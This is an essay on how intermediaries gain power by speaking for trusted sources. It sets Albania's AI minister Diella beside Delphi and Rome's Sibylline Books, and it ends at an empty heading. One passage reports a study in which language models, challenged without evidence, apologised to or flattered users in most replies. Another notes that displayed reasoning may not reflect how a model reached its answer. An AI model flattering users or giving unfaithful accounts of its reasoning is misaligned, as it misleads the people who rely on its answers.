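# Invoking AI as an unquestionable authority to gain and keep power

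## How a person can gain power by speaking for an oracle

An oracle, broadly, is any source whose answers people trust without being able to fully check them, such as a priestess, a sacred book or, in recent years, an AI system. Most people never consult an oracle directly. They usually depend on an intermediary, a person or institution that decides who may ask, words the questions, passes on the answers or acts on them. This gives the intermediary power, because people who cannot check the source have to take the intermediary's word for what the answer was and what follows from it.

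In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a computer-generated figure called Diella ("sun" in Albanian) as a government minister. He had promised that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free", according to Channels TV's *‘I’m Not Here To Replace People,’ Albania’s AI Minister Speaks To Parliament*. The following week, on 18 September, two large screens in parliament showed Diella as a woman in traditional dress giving a three-minute speech. *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes the line "I have no personal ambition or interests either." Channels TV reported that the origin of the speech was unclear. The opposition leader Sali Berisha, who has himself faced accusations of graft, asked, "Who will control Diella?" Opposition deputies banged on their desks, the session ended after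 25 minutes, and the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber.

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) oversees Diella, Albania's AI minister, and a speech published by the Albanian Government credits Diella to "Enion, Linda and others". In December 2025 a special court ordered measures including house arrest against senior AKSHI officials, in an inquiry into alleged corruption. Two months later, Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, described Diella as technically still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. By August 2026 the agency's director and deputy director faced charges of violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). No indictment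 had followed, and the development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders. In November 2026 Rama was still describing procurement run entirely with AI as an aim, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*.

In the Albanian case, a politician has so far made claims about a machine. The case raises the more general claim that whoever controls a trusted source can use its authority as their own. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1984), in *La délégation et le fétichisme politique*, called this the "oracle effect": a spokesperson lends a voice to a group and then speaks with the authority of the whole group. By modestly claiming to be nothing but a mouthpiece, a priest ends up speaking as God, which Bourdieu (1991), in *Language and Symbolic Power*, called "usurpatory ventriloquism". A minister without interests fits this pattern well, because the government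 that speaks through her seems to have none either.

Bourdieu had gods, nations and peoples in mind, which cannot interrupt their spokesmen. Speaking in a group's name therefore means speaking instead of it, as Hoffmann (2023) argues in *What makes a spokesperson?* An AI system differs because it returns answers, and some of them will displease the person who asked. The intermediary's control over it is less complete, and depends on what happens before and after the answer arrives.

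The best-known historical oracle stood at Delphi in central Greece, where a priestess, the Pythia, answered questions on behalf of the god Apollo for over a thousand years. Scott (2014), in *Delphi*, pieces the procedure together from sources that often conflict. The Pythia gave full consultations on only nine days a year. At dawn she bathed in a spring, while priests sprinkled cold water on a goat; if it shuddered, Apollo was willing. Envoys from cities and private inquirers then queued, with Delphians first, then Greeks whose city or tribe belonged to Delphi's governing council, then other Greeks, then foreigners. Delphi could reward its friends with the right to go to the front of their group. Everyone paid, apart from a few whom Delphi exempted. In 402 BC the city of Phaselis agreed to pay seven drachmas and two obols for a state inquiry and four obols for a private one. An outsider also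 needed a Delphian to accompany him into the temple. If inquirers sat in a separate room, as Plutarch (himself a priest there) wrote, then a priest probably carried the question to the Pythia. No ancient source makes clear whether the priests then wrote down, versified or invented her reply. According to Flower (2018), in *Understanding Delphi Through Tibet*, modern scholars are sharply divided over whether a Pythia could prophesy in verse without male help. The familiar picture of a raving woman whose babble the priests translated comes mostly from late Roman writers, several of them hostile to pagan religion.

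Historians also disagree over whether Delphi influenced events. Joseph Fontenrose concluded that the genuine replies had no direct influence on Greek states, which would make the oracle little more than a rubber stamp. McCallum (2017), in *Oracular Prophecy and Psychology in Ancient Greek Warfare*, calls this fundamentally wrong and argues that replies changed morale and, through it, strategy. Even if Fontenrose is right, a rubber stamp is useful to anyone who needs approval for a plan. Scott's account is a stronger challenge to the idea that speaking for an oracle brings power. Most inquirers asked whether it would be better to do X or Y, many replies were ambiguous, and the city then debated the matter further. Used this way, an oracle slows a decision and brings more people into it, whereas an intermediary gains the most power when the answer ends the debate.

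### From access to challenge

Consulting an oracle has six steps: someone gets access to it, asks a question, receives an answer, reports the answer, acts on it, and faces challenge from the people affected. These steps can be used to compare Delphi with a ministry that uses an AI system to rank bids for a road contract.

An intermediary's power starts with control over access, because people who cannot consult the oracle can neither ask their own question nor repeat someone else's to check the answer. Delphi's staff controlled the dates of consultation, the order of visitors and the fee, much as a ministry can control who logs in to an AI system. The intermediary can also limit the possible answers by choosing the question. "Is it better to do X or Y?" leaves out Z, and an official who asks the system to compare three firms excludes a fourth. The intermediary may also be able to influence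 the source directly. Ancient writers allege bribery at Delphi, and a technician can change an AI system's settings. Or the intermediary may simply repeat the question until the source gives a convenient answer.

Someone then has to report the oracle's answer to the others. Flower notes that each of Sparta's two kings appointed two officials to consult Delphi, and that the kings kept the texts of the replies but the officials also knew the contents, which gave some protection against misreporting. The poet Theognis called it impious to alter an oracle, which suggests that some people were tempted to do so. In the ministry, an official can quote the ranking and leave out the caveat printed underneath.

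Acting on the oracle's answer is a separate step, though it rarely looks like one. Bourdieu observed in a 1984 article that the oracle effect can justify a shift from the indicative to the imperative. Someone who goes from "this firm has the lowest risk score" to "sign with this firm" has chosen to turn a description into an order. The last step is challenging the answer, which an intermediary can make harder by keeping the grounds for it secret or by insisting that only specialists may dispute them. In Athens in 480 BC, by contrast, the assembly argued openly during the Persian invasion over what the Pythia had meant by a "wooden wall". According to Herodotus, the citizens preferred a politician's reading to that of the professional interpreters.

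Nobody needs to control all six steps. A perfectly accurate system is still useful to an official who alone decides what to ask it.

### Formal and real authority

An intermediary can gain power this way without holding high office. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. It models a superior and a subordinate, but the distinction also applies to a minister and an adviser.

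The minister must approve one project or none. With some effort, she learns the facts about the projects with probability *E*, and the adviser learns them with probability *e*. If she knows the facts, she picks her own favourite, whatever he recommends. If only he knows them, she does best to approve his proposal, because some projects are bad enough that choosing blind would be worse, and his favourite brings her, on average, a positive fraction *α* of what her own would. His choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

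In an invented example, the minister masters one file in five and the adviser nine in ten. She signs every decision, but his choice goes through in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases. If a heavier workload means she masters only one file in ten, the figure rises to 81 per cent. Aghion and Tirole count overload and urgency among the conditions that shift control to subordinates in this way. The minister still has good reason to sign files she has not mastered. With *α* at one half, and ignoring the effort of mastering files, she can expect 0.2 + (0.72 × 0.5) = 56 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 20 per cent if she refused to sign them.

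Aghion and Tirole were not writing about machines, but their distinction between hard and soft information can be applied to an adviser who cites one. The minister can verify hard information instantly and without effort, whereas she can treat soft information only as a suggestion. The claim "The system ranked this firm first" is soft unless she can inspect or rerun the ranking herself, even though it looks hard. She would also normally allow for the adviser's own interests. If the recommendation seems to come from something that has no interests, she may stop doing so and behave as if *α* were close to one, although its true value still depends on the adviser, who framed the question.

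A minister who signs because the ranking came from the system is showing deference, which means accepting an answer because of its source without judging the reasons oneself. Deference is often sensible, and daily life depends on it. A decision has legitimacy when the people it affects believe that a proper authority made it in a proper way. This is separate from whether they think the decision is correct. A losing bidder may think the ranking is mistaken and still accept the award as legitimate, or may think it is correct but object that no one with the right to decide looked at it. Entrenchment means making power hard to remove, so that it outlasts the decision or the trust that produced it. If only one agency can run the ranking system and read its records, that agency may keep its position long after people have stopped believing the rankings.

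### Obedience, shelter and honest use

An intermediary can use an oracle to get obedience and to avoid blame. Before or during a decision, the intermediary says "the system says so" to get a clerk to process the file or a bidder to give up. Afterwards, when someone wants to know who is responsible, the intermediary says "the system did it". Philosophers call this second use agency laundering when the speaker chose or controls the system.

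People will obey an AI system out of trust only if they think it is right. An official can escape blame as long as people think the system, rather than the official, made the decision, so even a discredited system may do. But each failure that an official blames on the system makes its next answer less persuasive. The oracle at Delphi largely avoided this problem. King Croesus of Lydia asked whether he would win a war against Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire, which turned out to be his own. On Scott's reading, the oracle's reputation survived because the answer was ambiguous and Croesus was at fault for misunderstanding it.

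Plenty of people rely on machines without seeking either gain. A pharmacist trusts the scale, and an engineer trusts the software that calculates the load on a beam. To tell such honest use from the other kind, it helps to ask whether the user would accept an answer that went against their own interest and whether they would let other people check it. The pharmacist would do both. She will throw out an expensive batch if the scale shows the wrong weight, and an inspector can check her scale against a second one.

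Both questions are needed. An official may let anyone inspect the rankings he cites but cite only those that favour his friends. Another may sincerely follow the system even when he dislikes its answers but let no one inspect it, so the people affected have only his word for that. The test also has weaknesses. Some refusals to disclose are reasonable, for instance where bidders would use the details to game the ranking. A manipulator can also accept a few minor answers he dislikes so that people trust him on a major one. The test works best when the user states the question and promises to follow the answer before anyone has seen it. There is still little information for applying the test in Albania. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but IntelliNews found in August 2026 that it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

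### Formulas, scores and language models

How much checking is possible depends heavily on the kind of system. People call at least three different kinds of system "the algorithm" or "the AI", and any of them can produce an automated decision, meaning one that software makes or largely determines.

A fixed formula is a rule that people wrote down. The ministry might give 60 points for price and 40 for quality, then award the road contract to the bidder with the highest total. Anyone with the bids can redo the sum by hand. Whoever set the weights and scored the quality holds the power.

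A statistical score is based on past cases. Engineers give a program the records of several thousand old contracts, each marked by whether it went wrong, and the program estimates how strongly features such as the age of the firm or the number of rival bidders were associated with contracts going wrong. It then gives each new bid a risk score. If the program is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 bids with a score of 0.3 will go wrong, but the score does not show which ones. A critic needs the data and the program to check the score. The people who built the program also chose which old contracts to include, what counts as going wrong, and how high a score disqualifies a firm, and these choices are hard to see from outside.

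A large language model is an AI system, like those behind chatbots, trained on vast amounts of text to answer written requests. The ministry could paste in all the bids and ask which is best. The reply depends on the prompt, which includes the request and any instructions the operator has added before it, often hidden from the user. Two officials who word the request differently may get different winners, and one official who sends the same request twice may too, because the model usually picks its words partly at random. The reply can also include fluent reasons for the ranking, but these may not match the computation that produced it. To check the reply properly, a critic would need the exact prompt, including any hidden instructions, the version of the model and enough repeated runs to see how much the answer varies.

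Diella's speech to parliament may have involved none of the three. Shehu says other people may write Diella's script. The face and voice belong to the actor Anila Bisha, who is suing over their use and says she agreed only to a year of it, for the assistant on a government website. If officials wrote the speech, they spoke for an oracle they had not consulted, so there was no answer to alter or misreport.

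## Why people accept an oracle's or a machine's word

An outside authority is useful to a group that cannot settle a question itself. If two factions in a city disagree about a law, a ruling by either faction's leader looks like a victory for that side and gives the other a reason to resist. Apollo belonged to neither faction, so the losers could accept his ruling without giving way to their rivals. Bowden's *Classical Athens and the Delphic Oracle* quotes a version of this explanation that the archaeologist Catherine Morgan gave in 1990. She wrote that divination helped create a consensus behind one solution to a difficult problem and kept leaders from seeming to act entirely on their own initiative. On her account, the leaders still had to work out a sound policy before anyone set off for Delphi.

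Morgan drew on Robert Parker's essay *Greek States and Greek Oracles* (1985). According to Gould's outline of the essay, Parker thought divination got people to act by giving them an objective and authoritative justification, and failed without that objectivity. Delphi's clients came from states that were often in conflict, which made it harder to dismiss the oracle as the tool of any one of them. Doubts about individual diviners did little damage, because people could blame a failed prophecy on the diviner's lack of skill and still believe in the oracle. According to Morgan, Parker also pointed out that asking a god for a sign implied an obligation to obey it. A minister who announces that an AI system's ranking will decide who wins a contract takes on a similar obligation, and so do the firms that bid on those terms.

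Parker linked the decline of oracles to the rise of other ways to confirm a decision. In democratic Athens, a vote of the assembly was enough to show that a decision was right, so the city needed a god's approval less. Sparta had no such democracy and put more faith in oracles. If Parker was right, an outside authority should appeal most to people who no longer accept how their own institutions settle disputes.

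### Whether Delphi changed decisions

An oracle can make a decision easier to accept without changing it. Parker found few cases in which an oracle altered the course of events, and thought that doing so was "somehow a perversion of its proper nature". In 1978 Fontenrose more bluntly denied any direct influence, but a year later W. K. Pritchett wrote that Delphi "certainly" had "immense influence". Powell (2009), in *Divination, Royalty and Insecurity in Classical Sparta*, contrasts the two views and asks how much Fontenrose's careful wording rules out, since he denied only "direct and active" influence and only for "genuine" responses.

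Which responses count as genuine depends on the test used. Fontenrose counted a response as historical only if a contemporary witness attested it. Few contemporary references survive from 750 to 450 BC, when Delphi's prestige was greatest, so his test rules out most of the evidence from that period in advance, as a contributor to The New York Review of Books objected. But a looser test lets in the stories of Herodotus, whose accounts of consultations Bowden does not trust either.

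Bowden still sides with those who think the oracle mattered. He argues that Athens consulted Delphi on questions that debate could not resolve, received clear answers and followed them, sometimes against its immediate interests. In the 350s, for example, the Athenians wanted to rent out some disputed sacred land to pay for repairs to a sanctuary, and the oracle told them not to cultivate it. But Bowden (2020), in *Athens and Delphi in the Classical Period*, counts only 14 credible responses to Athens between the end of the Persian Wars and the death of Alexander the Great, fewer than one a decade. Delphi may have had real influence over the few decisions that reached it and very little over everyday politics.

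An intermediary's power depends more on what the audience would have believed than on whether the surviving replies are genuine. Powell makes this point about the Spartan general Lysander, whose enemies claimed after his death that he had schemed to get oracles to endorse a reform of the kingship. Even if they made the story up, they must have expected other Spartans to find it plausible that words from Delphi could win people over.

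### A decision-maker from neither party

People may welcome a machine for the same reason that a divided city welcomed Apollo. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *Ad Machina*, tested this in the summer of 2024 by asking about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the US Federal Reserve's base interest rate. Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair at the time, was first appointed by Donald Trump, a Republican, and reappointed by Joe Biden, a Democrat, so the researchers could truthfully describe him to any participant as either party's choice.

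Support for handing the decision to AI was higher among respondents who heard that a president from the other party had appointed the chair. The message changed only some respondents' perception of him, and the researchers estimate that support for AI rose by over 45 per cent among them.

The experiment gave respondents information about the man AI would replace, but none about AI itself. Some of the support for machine decisions is therefore a wish to take decisions away from opponents, and a government that promises to let a machine decide may gain the most support among people who did not vote for it. This works only while those people see the machine as independent of the government. In Albania, the opposition's first question was who would control Diella. The result also may not carry over to decisions about someone's own benefits or bail, because the experiment concerned interest rates,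 which Americans already leave to unelected specialists.

### Stated trust and willingness to delegate

The best-known figure on trust comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which regularly surveys people around the world about AI. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that 58 per cent trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The index does not give the wording of the question or a separate trust figure for representatives. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* makes the same claim in a heading but supports it with answers to a different question. In three rounds between March and August 2025, each with about 1,000 people, respondents consistently said that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Both results are comparisons, so they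 could reflect a low opinion of politicians as easily as confidence in AI.

CIP also reports that 55 per cent trust AI chatbots, while only about 34 per cent trust the companies that make them. The wording again differs, because CIP asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests but whether companies do what is right. If most of the gap is real, it helps anyone who wants to speak through a chatbot, since people who distrust the speaker may still believe the chatbot's answer. But respondents probably had in mind a chatbot that they had chosen and could close at any time, and trusting that is different from trusting a system that a ministry uses to judge their tax return.

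Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked about that kind of system. They had 1,198 people in the UK each read three short descriptions of government work, one on tax, one on welfare benefits and one on assessing risk in bail decisions. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, while others had AI doing it and explained its benefits. The rest described AI with both its benefits and one drawback: that the state would come to depend on AI, that people might be unable to contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

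The description of AI's benefits raised average trust in government to 3.71, from 3.21 in the human version. It also raised people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points from 4.14, on a scale from 1 to 7 measured with statements such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces". Adding any of the drawbacks raised this score to about 5.4 and lowered trust in government below its level in the human version. Between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of people then wanted the state to use less AI.

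The benefits raised trust in both the software and the government, so a government can gain trust by using a machine that works well. It also has a reason to talk about speed and keep quiet about appeals. However, the descriptions presented the drawbacks as facts, which ministers would deny in a real dispute, and people answered immediately after reading.

Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv ran a field experiment to test whether such effects last and whether being subject to an algorithm's decisions changes people's views (summarised in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, 2026). They recruited more than 1,500 American workers on an online labour platform and first asked whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as parole, food stamps and police patrols. Most were opposed, especially where the decision was a punishment.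 The workers could then apply for a task that paid three dollars instead of one. The researchers told some, chosen at random, that an algorithm had judged them suitable or unsuitable, and told others that a named member of staff had. Whatever the decision, everyone did the same work, rating eight expert comments about either AI or fashion. Four to seven days later, what looked like an unrelated employer asked again for their views on AI in government.

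Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to workers' views on the use of AI in government, whether it had given them the better job or refused it. But workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put in less effort. Workers who had rated mostly favourable comments about AI, including those who had started out sceptical, became more supportive of its use in government than workers who had read about fashion. King's College London reports that reading about risks such as racial bias lowered support. The workers had little more than two dollars at stake, and a parent who wrongly loses child benefit because of an algorithm might draw broader conclusions.

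The experiment also shows that people's opinions of algorithms can be a poor guide to whether they obey them. Most of these workers opposed government by algorithm, yet they did the job an algorithm had assigned to them, though with less care. A benefit claimant may likewise despise an automated system and still answer all its questions because they need money for rent. Someone else may say in a survey that AI would govern better than politicians, then appeal when a computer rejects their own application. None of these studies observed people obeying or defying a government system, so officials cannot use them to predict how much resistance to expect. But the studies do suggest that a government can install such a system without first persuading people to like it.

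### Automation bias and selective adherence

Unlike the public, many officials can see the evidence and have the power to overrule the system. But they may still show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An official with this bias might sign a contract with the firm the system ranked first, despite having a letter on her desk that says the firm is insolvent.

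Much of the research comes from medicine. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which clinicians saw an AI system's explanation that contradicted known medical facts. Some of them concluded that "the model must know something I don't". The paper also cites experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, in which AI explanations made lay people more likely to follow the machine, including when it was wrong, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. An office that replaces experienced staff with cheaper ones who only review the system's output may therefore lose the people most able to catch its errors.

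Officials may also follow an algorithm's advice mainly when it fits their prejudices, a possibility that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc called "selective adherence" in 2023. Suppose a system flags benefit claims for fraud, and a caseworker acts on nine in ten flags against immigrants but only six in ten equally strong flags against everyone else. His overall rate of agreement with the system would look like ordinary trust, and the bias would appear only if someone compared the two groups.

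Automation bias and selective adherence give power to different people. Whoever controls the system controls the result if officials follow every output, but officials who follow only the outputs they like keep their discretion and can make their decisions look impartial. Something similar may happen when people use chatbots privately. Of CIP's respondents, 44.5 per cent said that talking to AI had made them more certain of their beliefs, and 4.8 per cent said it had made them less certain. Those who became more certain may have picked out the answers they liked, or the chatbots may have agreed with them too readily.

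Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer, and products often show users these steps or a summary of them. Lack and colleagues argue that visible reasoning makes a system look like something that thinks, and so like something a person could defer to. Whether people do defer to it depends on whether they also believe it knows more than they do.

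Their paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no new experiment, so it does not show how much visible reasoning changes behaviour. The indirect evidence is mixed. Earlier studies of medical AI found that almost every kind of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to a system's advice, but did not necessarily make them better at telling good advice from bad. Lack and colleagues also mention that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to its sources, though many may not care enough about the answer to check. Displayed reasoning is still useful to an intermediary, such as an official who can read it out to a rejected applicant. The applicant will find it harder to argue with than a score alone, even if the steps do not match how the model reached its answer.

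### When deference is justified

An official who follows a machine may be acting reasonably rather than out of bias or laziness, because it usually makes sense to believe a source that knows more than oneself. Philosophers disagree about how far this deference should go. Linda Zagzebski defends the strictest position, preemptionism, for human authorities. On this view, a person should stop weighing her own reasons for and against a claim and accept the authority's answer in their place. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether the same holds for an AI system that is demonstrably more reliable than its user.

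The main argument for preemptionism is the authority's track record. Suppose an official and an AI system each predict whether 1,000 contractors will finish on time. The system is right 900 times and the official 700 times, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 340 contractors, and the system will be right about 270 of those. The official gets 900 right if she always follows the system, but only 800 if she overrules it in half of the disagreements and is no better than chance at picking which half.

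Lange accepts the appeal of this argument but thinks three standard objections to preemptionism are stronger when the authority is a machine. The first is that no authority considers everything. The official may know that a contractor's foreman has just resigned, which is not in the data. Because the system is usually right, she may assume it has already allowed for this. The second is that deference can trap people with a bad authority. A human expert who has gone wrong may hesitate, contradict himself or break the rules of his field, and Lange argues that AI systems lack such clear signs of failure. The third is that people who set aside their own reasons need something in return. A doctor can usually work out why a colleague reached a diagnosis, but a system that returns only a verdict gives her no understanding to replace her own.

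Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which the machine's answer is a strong reason that a person adds to her other reasons. In practice she should defer by default and hold back in four situations. For a ministry that uses a system to rank bids, these might be:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved itself, for instance if engineers tested it on roads and the contract is for a hospital.
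- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors, such as a habit of marking down new firms.
- A person or system of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The official has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the foreman's resignation.

In ordinary cases this gives the same result as preemptionism, since the official follows the system unless she has a specific reason not to. The two views differ on whether people can recognise such a reason. The official will beat the system's score of 900 if she can spot and override even a few of the 70 files on which she is right and it is wrong, but she will fall below that score if she overrides it merely because she feels strongly about a file. A preemptionist can say that people are bad at telling a good reason from a strong feeling, and Lange can answer that they will get worse at it if they stop trying.

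The four conditions also require information the official may not have: how the system was tested, what errors it has made, what a rival system would output and which facts went into the answer. An intermediary who controls the system may be the only person who knows these things. Her deference can then be reasonable given everything she has seen and still leave her under that person's control.

Lange's argument is also only about what to believe. Perfect predictions of which families will fall behind on rent do not settle whether the state should evict or help them. Someone who tells the public to accept the policy because the predictions are accurate is asking people to defer to the system on a question that its track record does not cover.

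### Why better machines are harder to check

As AI systems outperform experts at more tasks, following them becomes more sensible and checking them uncovers fewer errors. Suppose the system in the example improves and gets 990 of the 1,000 files right, while the official still gets 700. They now disagree on 304 files, and if she reinvestigates all of them, she will confirm the system's answer 297 times and find only 7 errors. She also needs much stronger evidence to overrule it. With the weaker system, she needed evidence about four times as likely to turn up if the system was wrong as if it was right. With the better one, the evidence has to be more than 42 times as likely.

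An official whose system is usually right will sensibly check it less often. When an answer looks odd, she will usually be right to assume that it reflects something she missed. But this also makes the remaining errors harder to catch, because she will assume the same about a false answer that someone has planted.

The natural way to test an expert is to challenge his answer and see how well he defends it. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tried this on 14 language models, ranging from small older ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked each model questions on subjects such as health, law and history, challenged its answers with objections such as "That's baseless", and collected 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, and apologised to the user, praised them or otherwise sided with them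 in 85 per cent. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59 per cent of those still kept the claim. The share of replies that dropped the claim altogether ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 40 per cent for a small DeepSeek model.

The challenges in this experiment came from templates and contained no new evidence, so a changed answer was only a response to pressure. Keeping the same answer doesn't prove it right, either. An official who argues with the system may get an apology and the same ranking, or a new ranking because she complained, but either way she hasn't learned which firm is best.

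A better way to check a source whose workings nobody can follow is to measure its results. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients who take them do better. Lack and colleagues draw on the philosopher Alex London to argue that trust in medical AI should likewise rest on well-designed studies of outcomes. They add that most earlier studies claiming that AI had beaten clinicians were too poorly designed to show it. For the ministry, this would mean recording the system's rankings, waiting to see which roads were built on time, and comparing the results with those of contracts awarded without it. People could make this comparison without understanding the system or being cleverer than it, but they would need the complete record, including the rankings that turned out badly, and the ministry usually holds that record.

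## How control of access turns into lasting power

A ministry that keeps the only record of an AI system's answers can change some of them before anyone else sees them. But if it changes too many, people who listen to the ministry will do worse than people who use their own judgement, and will eventually stop listening. An invented model shows where that limit is and what changes it.

Suppose an oracle answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 per cent of the time, while the public, judging alone, is right 60 per cent of the time. The only way to reach the oracle is through a gatekeeper, an intermediary who controls all access to it. He passes on its answers but secretly reverses a share *f* of them, without knowing which are correct. An answer he leaves alone is right 90 per cent of the time. An answer he reverses is right only if the oracle had it wrong, which happens 10 per cent of the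 time. The answers that reach the public are therefore right with probability

0.9 × (1 − *f*) + 0.1 × *f* = 0.9 − 0.8*f*

People do better by following him than by judging for themselves as long as this exceeds 0.6. That holds when *f* is below 0.375, so he can reverse nearly three in every eight answers and still be worth following.

If the public gains a second source that is right 85 per cent of the time, the gatekeeper has to beat 0.85 instead of 0.6, and his limit falls to 6.25 per cent, or one answer in sixteen. In general, if the oracle is right with probability *q* and the public's best alternative with probability *r*, the limit is (*q* − *r*) / (2*q* − 1). For an oracle that is right 90 per cent of the time, this gives:

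| Accuracy of the public's best alternative | Share of answers the gatekeeper can reverse |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 85% | 6.25% |
| 90% | 0% |

Although the second source is worse than the oracle, it cuts the gatekeeper's limit by five-sixths, from 37.5 to 6.25 per cent. A more competent public also lowers the limit, by 12.5 points for every ten points of accuracy that people gain on their own. Making the oracle perfect would raise the limit only from 37.5 to 40 per cent without a rival source, but from 6.25 to 15 per cent with one. A gatekeeper who faces competition therefore has a strong reason to keep the oracle better than its rival.

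Competition limits how many answers he can reverse, but he may need to reverse only a few, such as those that decide the largest contracts. Suppose he handles 1,000 questions a year and reverses the answers to 50. That is 5 per cent, which is below the limit even with the rival. His reports are still right 86 per cent of the time, so people who care only about average accuracy should keep following him.

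He is also hard to catch by comparing his reports with the rival's. If the two sources make independent errors, they will disagree on 22 per cent of questions when he is honest and on 24.8 per cent when he reverses one answer in twenty. An auditor would need well over a thousand questions to tell those rates apart reliably. An auditor with direct access to the oracle could instead re-ask 50 questions picked at random and have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one reversal, provided the oracle gives the same answer twice. Language models often do not, so a single mismatch would prove less.

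The model assumes that people know how accurate each source is, treat every question as equally important, and either follow the gatekeeper on everything or ignore him. In practice, they may know the oracle's accuracy only from the gatekeeper, which gives him more power, or they may trust him on the weather but ignore him on his own salary, which gives him less. The gatekeeper's power in the model also depends only on trust, so he loses all of it once people find a better source. Lasting power needs something that remains when trust is gone, such as soldiers, land or a court whose judgments people have to obey. The keepers of several real oracles had these things, which makes it hard to tell how much of their power came from the oracle.

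### Rome's Sibylline Books

The Sibylline Books were Greek prophetic verses that the Roman state consulted in emergencies such as plagues, defeats and alarming omens. According to legend, Rome's last king bought them from an old woman and entrusted them to two senators. The Byzantine historian Zonaras, translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Superbus buys the Sibylline Books; Marcus Acillius executed* (2016), writes that these keepers could not fully understand the verses and had to pay two Greeks to interpret them. One keeper, Marcus Acillius, took a bribe to let outsiders copy part of the text, and the Romans put him in a leather sack and threw him into the sea. The story may be invented, but it shows how seriously later writers thought Rome took its monopoly on the verses.

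From 367 BC a college of ten priests looked after the Books. *Priests and Senators* (O'Brien and Vervaet, 2020) traces how it worked until 104 BC. The priests consulted the Books only when the Senate told them to, then reported the verses they thought relevant. The Senate approved and published the rites meant to calm the gods. Outsiders could not attend the consultation, but this hardly excluded the Senate, because most of the priests were senators or soon would be. Of the 29 members whose names survive, 15 became consuls, the highest elected officials, and nine held lower offices. The Books filled only three scrolls and the verses were probably vague, so the priests had plenty of freedom in applying them. But they had much less freedom to intervene unasked. In 143 BC they repeatedly warned against bringing a new aqueduct to the Capitol, and the Senate overruled them in favour of the aqueduct's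 influential builder.

O'Brien and Vervaet conclude that the Senate used the college to pursue political aims under cover of divine approval. Their evidence that the Senate controlled the college is strong, but their evidence about its motive is weaker, since a senator who truly feared the gods would have followed the same procedure as one who did not. Some Romans did suspect a trick. In Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), the priests announce a Sibylline warning against sedition while the tribunes, who represented the common people, are trying to pass a law. The tribunes complain that the warning is meant to stop them. Livy was writing more than four centuries after the supposed event, so the complaint may reflect what Romans of his own time found plausible more than what the tribunes actually said.

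A dispute in 56 BC shows how much authority the Sibylline Books had when the Senate was divided. Ptolemy XII of Egypt had fled from his angry subjects to Rome, where he spent heavily on bribes to get his throne back. The Alexandrians sent a hundred envoys to argue against him, and he had most of them murdered on the way. The Senate gave the job of restoring him to Lentulus Spinther, the governor of Cilicia, though some wanted Pompey, Rome's most powerful general, to do it. After lightning struck a statue of Jupiter, the priests opened the Books. According to Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (1914 translation), they found a verse about a king of Egypt who would come asking for help. The Romans were to give him friendship, but not to "succour him with any great force".

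It was illegal to reveal a Sibylline verse to the people without a Senate vote. A tribune named Gaius Cato feared that the Senate would suppress this one, so he brought the priests before a crowd and made them recite it. Their hesitation made the crowd more insistent. The Senate could no longer decide whether to publish the verse, and it dropped its plan to send an army with the king. Senators then argued over whether Spinther should restore him without troops or Pompey should escort him with two attendants. Many feared that the second plan would make Pompey even stronger. Cicero, who was working for Spinther, wrote to him in January that the Senate accepted the religious objection out of ill will towards the king and resentment of his bribes, not out of piety. On that view, the verse gave senators a respectable reason to block a plan they already opposed.

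The Sibyl's verse delayed Ptolemy's return to the throne by about a year. In 55 BC Pompey sent orders to Aulus Gabinius, the governor of Syria, and Ptolemy offered Gabinius an enormous bribe. Gabinius invaded Egypt and restored the king. According to Cassius Dio, the ban from the people and the Sibyl only led Gabinius to charge more. At his trial, his supporters argued that the verse referred to another king at another time, and that it specified no punishment. The jurors, many of whom he had paid, acquitted him. A second jury convicted him of plundering his province, partly because he had expected to win and so had spent less on bribes.

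The Senate's monopoly on the Sibylline verses therefore worked as long as senators agreed on who should command the armies. When they disagreed, a tribune with a crowd could break the monopoly, and a governor with legions could ignore what the verses said. The emperor Augustus later rebuilt the monopoly. According to the biographer Suetonius, he burned more than 2,000 prophetic writings, kept only a selection of the Sibylline verses, and moved them to the temple of Apollo beside his house. He already controlled the army by then, so destroying the rival prophecies removed a possible challenge to the power he already had.

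### The Aro oracle

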